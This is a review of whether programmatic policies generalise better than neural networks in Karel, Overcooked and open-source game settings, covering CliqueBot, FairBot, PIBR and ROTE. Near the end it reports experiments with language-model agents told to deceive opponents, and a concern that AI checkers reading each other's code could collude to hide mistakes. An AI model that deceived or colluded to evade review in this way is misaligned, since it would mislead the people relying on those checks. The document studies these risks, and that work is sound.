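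Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs might also lose their robustness if a better search made them as fast as the original networks. They didn't test this, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that stable logic protects programs, because a program optimised for one track can be just as specialised as a network.

The Karel results are stronger evidence about the effect of inputs. Earlier researchers trained LEAPS programs and two kinds of neural agent on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells, then tested them on 100 × 100 grids. One neural agent received the whole grid, while the other had a recurrent memory and received only the local facts available to the programs, such as whether the way ahead was clear.

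Rajabpour and colleagues kept the local facts but replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that also received the agent's last action. The last action matters because Karel's surroundings can be identical whether it is climbing or descending a staircase. The table shows the average scores on the large grids, out of 1.

| Task | Program (LEAPS) | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, local facts | Simple network, local facts and last action |
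|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The network that received the whole grid had scored 1.00 on the small versions of StairClimber and Maze, so it had learned those tasks but couldn't transfer what it learned to larger grids. With only local facts, a network can learn a strategy such as following the wall on the right, which works in a maze of any size. Local facts alone weren't enough, because the recurrent network also had them and often failed even on the small grids. The simple network also benefited from an extensive search for good training settings, whereas the scores for the other three methods come from the original paper.

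In the parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The program is a state machine that switches between a few modes. In one mode, the car moves forward and left until it is close to the car in front, and in the next it reverses to the right. Rajabpour and colleagues had to write a reward to train a network, because the original task had only checks for unsafe moves. They trained the program 30 times and the network 15 times, and tested each resulting policy from 100 starting positions.

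| | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved every training position | 6% | 40% |
| Runs that solved every test position | 6% | 0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more successful in the narrower gaps, but none that mastered the training positions solved all the new ones. Two of the 30 programs solved every position in both sets. This is the best sign in the three tasks that a program's form can help it generalise reliably, but two successes are very few.

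### Tasks that might really need a program

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would require skills that networks struggle to learn, such as using a stack or a queue. Their example is finding the shortest path through a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work. Breadth-first search solves this by keeping a queue of places to explore and visiting the nearest first. A recurrent network could do the same in principle, but researchers have found it hard to train one to do so.

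They tested the idea with FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, which solved every test maze on both the 20 × 20 grids used in training and the larger 100 × 100 grids. A recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11 out of 1, respectively.

However, the program they print reads the full wall map and the goal's position, although they describe the agent as sensing only the cells around it. If the network received only that local information, the comparison has the same fault they found in earlier work. The language model had probably also seen breadth-first search many times in its training data. The argument about queues is plausible, but a fair test would give both agents the map or make both explore without it.

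Overcooked makes little use of this strength of programs. The obvious use for such an algorithm is planning a route, which a hand-written routine already does in KnowPC and Co-π-tree.

### Moving a policy tree between kitchens

None of those tasks involved a partner. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in Overcooked with Co-π-tree, in which a language model writes the policy tree before play. They developed a tree in one layout, with a human proxy as the practice partner, and used it unchanged in the others. They measured how much of the usual performance remained:

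Retention(s, t) = 100% · R(s → t) / R(t → t).

R(s → t) is the average score that a policy developed in kitchen s gets in kitchen t, and R(t → t) is the average score that the same method's policy developed in kitchen t gets there.

ProAgent, which queries a language model throughout the game, had the best retention because it could make a new plan for each kitchen. The trees also transferred well, without further queries to the language model. Their retention was near or above 100% for several pairs of kitchens, though it was lower for Forced Coordination. The self-play network transferred poorly, with retention near zero in some kitchens.

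For other pairs, Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the network. The size of its input depends on the size of the kitchen, so a network from one kitchen may not accept the grid from another. They padded smaller grids with zeros where possible and marked the remaining pairs as impossible to run. Those pairs show that the input formats were incompatible, but they are weak evidence about what the network had learned.

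Retention can also mislead about how well an agent plays. If one method scores 60 points in both its own kitchen and a new one, its retention is 100%. A method whose score falls from 160 to 120 retains only 75%, but it scores twice as much in the new kitchen. A value above 100% means a tree from another kitchen beat the tree written for that kitchen, so the local tree was probably not very good.

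The confound is especially strong here because the tree's input contains no locations, only facts such as what each chef is holding, and these have the same format in almost every kitchen. The exception is Forced Coordination, whose prompt adds counts of the objects on the counters and restricts which actions the agent can take. This may partly explain why transfer was weaker there. A network given the same facts would run in any of the other four kitchens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

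### Training networks in many kitchens

A network can also learn to handle a moving pot if it sees pots in many places. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, used this approach to train their CEC agents. Training with many partners maximises the first of these averages, and CEC maximises the second:

E_ρ [ J(π, ρ, m) ]  and  E_m [ J(π, π, m) ].

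The first average covers many partners in one kitchen, while the second covers many kitchens with a copy of the agent as its only partner.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two agents must stand on different green squares. The agents lose 1 point each step and earn 3 points for every step they are both in place. Self-play agents learned habits such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which failed with partners that had learned the opposite. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better with unfamiliar partners, but failed when the squares moved.

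A CEC agent that had never trained on the standard arrangement achieved 93.1% of the maximum score there with a separately trained partner. An ideal pair would achieve 95.5%, or (−3 + 2 · 97) / 200, because it would take three steps to reach the squares and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps.

This result is surprising because CEC agents practise only with copies of themselves. A likely explanation is that a habit such as "go up" stops working when the squares and starting positions change every game. The agent then has to track where its partner and the squares are, which also helps with a partner it has never met.

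For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five standard layouts, removes everything else, and places pots, dispensers, dishes and serving hatches at random. It keeps at least one of each within reach so that the chefs can always make soup. It sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees, and it adds extra walls to bring every kitchen to 9 × 9 cells so that all inputs are the same size.

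The agents played with separately trained partners in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones from the generator. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents, which had each trained in a single kitchen, scored 0 in all 100 new kitchens. CEC did significantly better there. In the standard kitchens, it averaged 130.5 points and beat the agents that had trained in those kitchens.

Extra training in one standard kitchen raised CEC's score there but made it perform worse in the 100 new kitchens. Specialising can therefore make a network worse in new settings, as it did with the fast racing networks.

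CEC trained in kitchens with the same five sets of walls as the test kitchens. The generator excluded only kitchens whose pots, dispensers and other fixtures were in the same places as in the test kitchens. These results are therefore evidence that CEC can handle objects in new positions, which Gu and colleagues also tested, but not that it can handle rooms with unfamiliar shapes.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with CEC scored significantly higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than teams with E3T, which had trained in the same kitchen. But people rated CEC as the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who is playing badly can lower the team's score. Single-kitchen agents that had trained in a different kitchen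 couldn't cooperate with people at all.

Varied training takes a lot of computation, however. Each CEC agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes at least five hours at the simulator's top speed of 10 million steps per minute, and its scores were still improving at the end. Jha and colleagues also combined CEC with E3T to vary both the kitchen and the partner, but this agent averaged only 28.2 points in the standard kitchens. A later method, CECP, combined the two kinds of variety more successfully, so the low score seems to come from the training method rather than a limit on what networks can do.

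### How much the old kitchens test partners

Gessler and colleagues attribute most failures in the standard kitchens to unfamiliar situations, and they use a small game to show how such failures can look like failures to coordinate. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so Bob can always tell which animal she saw by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd.

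Although the players don't need to agree on anything, self-play agents failed with strangers because they had only learned about the buttons their own partner used. Bob played perfectly once he had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. A program could do the same with the rule "if the bulb's number is odd, guess dog", provided its language can test for odd numbers. A short rule like this handles a new partner's unfamiliar buttons well.

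Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens that require more than coping with unfamiliar situations. The recipe changes, only one chef can see it, and a wrong delivery loses 20 points. In Grounded Coordination, a chef can press a button, for a small penalty, to show both chefs the recipe. In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no button, but the chefs find out whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out what their signals mean. In Demo Cook, one chef has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

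The table shows average scores in the simplest version of each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its own copy | Self-play, with a stranger | Training from more varied states, with a stranger | Other-Play, with a stranger | Fictitious Co-Play, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
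| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Training from more varied states had solved most of the problem in the old kitchens. The same training helped a lot in Demo Cook, but in the other two kitchens the agents still lost points on average with unfamiliar partners.

These kitchens would be a much harder test of the claim that stable logic helps with new partners. If an onion on the counter means "onion soup" to one partner and "broccoli soup" to another, no fixed response to that onion works with both. A program would have to remember what happened after earlier signals and change its response. A person could write such a rule in a few lines, but KnowPC's language has no memory, so it couldn't express the rule. Gessler and colleagues tested only neural agents, so we don't know how programs would do.

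### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest finding is that input design matters a great deal, since a simple network with the right inputs matched or beat LEAPS's programs on every large Karel grid. Varied training can also make networks robust to new kitchens without anyone specifying which facts are relevant, though it takes a lot of computation. There is much less evidence that writing a policy as a program helps when inputs and training are equal.

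Whether a policy is a program or a network could still matter when familiar facts occur in unfamiliar combinations. A rule that tests two facts ignores all the others, whereas a network usually gives some weight to every input. Suppose that in training, a soup was ready whenever a dish was on the counter. A network might learn to treat the dish as a sign that soup is ready, and then make mistakes in a kitchen where people leave dishes out all the time. A program that tests only for a ready soup wouldn't make this mistake, although a search could also produce a program that tests for the dish.

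A matched experiment in Overcooked would train eight kinds of agent, one for each combination of these choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the policy | Decision tree | Neural network |
| Input | Named conditions | Grid of cells |
| Training | One kitchen | Many generated kitchens |

All agents should choose from the same macro-actions, use the same path-finding routine and train with the same partners. The trees that receive a grid could test individual cells with questions such as "is there a pot here?" Researchers would then test every agent with both familiar and unfamiliar partners in both familiar and rearranged kitchens. They should include kitchens with hidden recipes, and report how many training runs fail as well as the average score.

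When the inputs are named conditions, moving a pot to another spot within reach doesn't change the input for either trees or networks, so the rearranged kitchens also need to produce new combinations of conditions. If the trees' scores fall less than the networks' in those kitchens, the form of the policy explains part of the difference. If trees and networks do equally well with named conditions but both fail with the grid, the advantage comes from the inputs. If agents with a grid do as well after training in many kitchens, designers can either name the important facts themselves or train the agent enough to learn them.

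## Can other machines make use of a readable policy?

Lin and colleagues argue that programs have a particular advantage when the partner reading the policy is another agent, because a language model can interpret source code but no agent can make sense of another's network weights.

An agent that can't read its partner's policy has to infer it from the partner's moves. If the partner is still learning, its earlier moves came from a policy it no longer follows. If the partner is also trying to predict the agent, each has to guess what the other expects. Lin and colleagues point out that both problems disappear if the agents show each other their policies before they play.

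### Why weights are hard to read

A network that takes another network's weights as input needs an input for each weight, which could mean millions of inputs. If both agents do this, enlarging one network to fit the other's weights adds weights that the other must then fit, so no size is large enough for both.

The order of the weights is also arbitrary, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A single layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings. A reader would have to learn that they all describe the same policy, and Lin and colleagues know of no workable way to do this. Source code is much shorter, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it.

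An agent can use a network without interpreting its weights. In Overcooked, where both chefs see the whole kitchen, an agent with a copy of its partner's network could run it on the current state and get the exact probability of each move the partner might make. Lin and colleagues' argument is about understanding a network, but an agent may not need to understand its partner to predict it. Prediction becomes difficult when both agents use this method, since each simulation may have to include a simulation of the other, and so on without end.

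### Programs that cooperate because they read each other

Lin and colleagues build on the idea of program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Two programs p and q are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting something else:

U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q)  and  U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′)  for all programs p′ and q′,

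where U₁ and U₂ are the players' payoffs.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide once whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

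Ordinarily, defecting is better whatever the other player does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's CliqueBot defects, and player 1 gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Player 1 therefore loses at least 2 points by switching, and the same is true for player 2.

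The arrangement is fragile, as Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If player 1 adds a comment, which has no effect when the program runs, the codes no longer match. Both programs then defect and the players get 1 each, although neither player wanted a different outcome. CliqueBot also can't cooperate with a stranger's program unless the stranger happens to write exactly the same text.

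*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each has to prove something about a program that is waiting for a proof about the first. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
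2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. One can prove this from FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Adding a comment to a program doesn't matter, because the proof is about what the program does. Other programs can't exploit FairBot either. If the other program defects, there is no valid proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

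A real program can't search for a proof forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length and still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. They checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Proving what an arbitrary program will do is much harder. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that cooperation based on such proofs has worked only for agents written in a special logical language. In a 2013 tournament where ordinary programs received each other's code, the top three ignored the code and played at random. Lin and colleagues instead have a language model read the code, which works with any program but can't guarantee what the program will do.

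### Writing a program for a known partner

Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response (PIBR), uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to improve two agents' programs in turn:

1. One agent's program stays the same while o4-mini reads it and writes a program for the other agent.
2. The method runs the new program in a protected environment and reports any errors to the model.
3. The two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of the states, moves and rewards.
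4. A technique called TextGrad turns this feedback into written advice and uses it to revise the model's prompt. The model then writes an improved program.
5. After a fixed number of revisions, the agents swap roles.
6. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

Only the language model reads the agents' code, and it does so while writing their programs. The finished programs don't read each other, so an agent can't respond to a change in its partner's code unless the model writes it a new program. FairBot, by contrast, examines whatever program it is paired with.

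Lin and colleagues tested PIBR on three small games and a foraging task. The agents had the same interests in all four, but coordination can still be hard, as the Climbing Game shows. Each agent chooses 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the number in the table for that pair of choices.

| | Partner chooses 0 | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
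| Agent chooses 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If each agent assumes that the other chooses at random, both will choose 2 and get 5. The partner can then raise this to 6 by switching to 1, and the agent can raise it to 7 by also switching to 1. They get stuck at 7, because either agent would lose heavily by switching to 0 alone.

PIBR reached the best result of 11 each almost immediately. It also found the best outcome in the other two small games, in one case after a single update. But reading the partner's code can't fully explain the result of 11, since the best response to a partner who always chooses 1 is still 1. The language model probably chose 0 from the start because 11 was the highest payoff. Both final programs play 0 every time and include a comment asking the partner to do the same, so a one-line message could have achieved the same result.

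The foraging task was harder. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid had to stand next to each piece of food and pick it up together, and they lost points for taking longer. Some games came close to the best score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later steps, and some generated programs failed to run. Lin and colleagues kept the programs from step 16, which had the highest total reward, and acknowledge that the method needs to become more reliable.

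One of the published foraging programs counts its partner's moves towards each food over the last five steps. The language model had read the partner's code, but it still wrote a program that infers the partner's intentions from its movements. This makes sense because the partner chooses its target partly at random, so reading its code isn't enough to know which food it will pick.

Lin and colleagues didn't compare PIBR with a neural method or with the same language model working without the partner's code. The second comparison matters more for their argument, because it would show what reading the code adds. Hennes and colleagues made a similar comparison in competitive games, where programs were more robust when the model was given information about its opponents. In PIBR, the same model wrote both programs and adjusted them to each other, so the results don't show how well PIBR would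 work with an unfamiliar partner's code.

### How well language models read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read programs. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. They repeated the test with the names of the programs' classes hidden, and again with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. They told every model to reason step by step except o4-mini, which reasons by default.

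| Model | Original names | Class names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The better models seem to follow a program's logic instead of relying on its names. They made more mistakes with programs that use random choices. Newer models would probably do better, but the task is a yes-or-no question about one very simple partner. A chef would need to know what its partner will do in thousands of kitchen states.

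Agents can benefit from cooperating even if they sometimes misread each other's code. Suppose two agents each cooperate only if they judge the other's code to be cooperative, and each is right with probability q, independently of the other. With the payoffs above, each agent expects 1 + 3q − q² points, while an agent that always defects expects 5 − 4q against one of them. Cooperating conditionally therefore scores higher than always defecting if q is above about 0.63. At q = 0.88, the expected scores are 2.87 and 1.48. This assumes that mistakes are accidental, but an opponent might write code designed to mislead.

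### When language models play with open code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for both sides of a game. After each set of ten moves, each side could read the other's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all scored highest with a cooperative partner. The selfish and deceptive agents made moderate gains by taking advantage of the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents protected themselves by writing code to counter their opponents' tricks.

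The programs themselves examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Yet only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. As in PIBR, most of the adaptation happened when the language model rewrote the program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population of agents with open code, in which the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that are worth more to the other player, the selfish agents always took over.

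Glass used plain English descriptions of strategies instead of code. In his game, a language model reads both players' descriptions and decides whether one player splits a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. Strategies that shared only with cooperative players did better than those that always shared or always kept the money.

Glass argues that if a language model has to summarize an opponent's program anyway, the model is relying on the summary and the code is unnecessary. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can also recognize the same strategy in different words, though it sometimes misjudges a cooperative player. With a sum of 60, a player loses about five times as much by being refused a share as by giving one, so it is important for the player's policy to be easy to read correctly.

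His argument weakens the case for programs, since a network can come with a plain-English description too, as Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi agents did. However, Glass's players are bound by their descriptions because the language model acts on the descriptions directly, whereas a network isn't bound by its description.

### Inferring a program by watching

A partner may not have to share its code at all. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, introduced ROTE, which watches an agent and writes programs that could explain its behaviour. A language model proposes many Python programs, and ROTE gives each program λ a weight based on how well it fits the actions so far:

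weight(λ) ∝ prior(λ) · Πₜ P(aₜ | oₜ, λ).

Here oₜ is what the agent observed at step t and aₜ is what it did. P is 1 − ε if the program predicted that action, and ε divided by the number of other actions if it didn't. With six actions and ε = 0.1, these values are 0.9 and 0.02, so each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely than one that was right. ROTE then runs the most likely programs and combines their predictions according to their weights.

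In a grid world where agents followed simple routines, ROTE predicted their actions better than a neural network trained to imitate them, a language model asked directly for the next move, and a method that infers goals and beliefs. It also beat these methods when ten people acted out the routines, and it predicted their next moves about as accurately as human observers did. The observers were better at predicting some behaviour, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

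The inferred programs also carried over to new layouts better than the other methods did, though their predictions were less accurate there than in the original layouts. ROTE is slow at first because it has to write the programs, but it can then make many predictions quickly.

ROTE also did well in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents. This shows that code can usefully describe an agent whose policy is a neural network. Networks can also learn about a partner internally, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found, but that knowledge is harder to inspect or reuse than code.

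Jha and colleagues measured only prediction, so it remains unclear whether ROTE's programs would help an agent cooperate better. *RevengeBench* (2026) has agents reconstruct another player's policy as code in strategic games, then measures whether the code helps them play.

### When the code is wrong or the reader is hostile

An agent that relies on its partner's code must trust the partner to run it. Lin and colleagues justify this assumption for fully cooperative games, where nobody gains by lying. But even an honest partner might switch to a newer version, or share rules that depend on a hidden routine, as KnowPC's rules do.

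Lin and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that can commit an agent to a particular program, although these bring new security risks. Another solution would be to treat the shared program as one of ROTE's hypotheses. If the partner stopped following the program, its weight would quickly fall. When one designer controls every agent, as in Gallego's experiments, the designer can give them all the same program.

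A readable policy can be exploited when agents' interests differ. A deterministic Rock-Paper-Scissors program loses every round to an opponent that can run a copy of it. Choosing each move at random with equal probability prevents this, because knowing the code gives no advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program FairBot avoids exploitation by cooperating only with programs that cooperate in return.

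Agents can also reveal only part of their policy. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma as they received more information about each other. They see this as a possible danger, because AI systems meant to check one another's work could instead cooperate to hide mistakes. A designer might therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

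### What this means for human readers

None of these experiments had people read a program. The observers in Jha and colleagues' study watched recorded behaviour, and Lin and colleagues call their programs human-interpretable without testing that claim.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, replacing every name in a program with a meaningless string lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only about three percentage points. A designer whose agent will work only with other machines could therefore use long programs with meaningless names, which would be a poor choice for a human partner.
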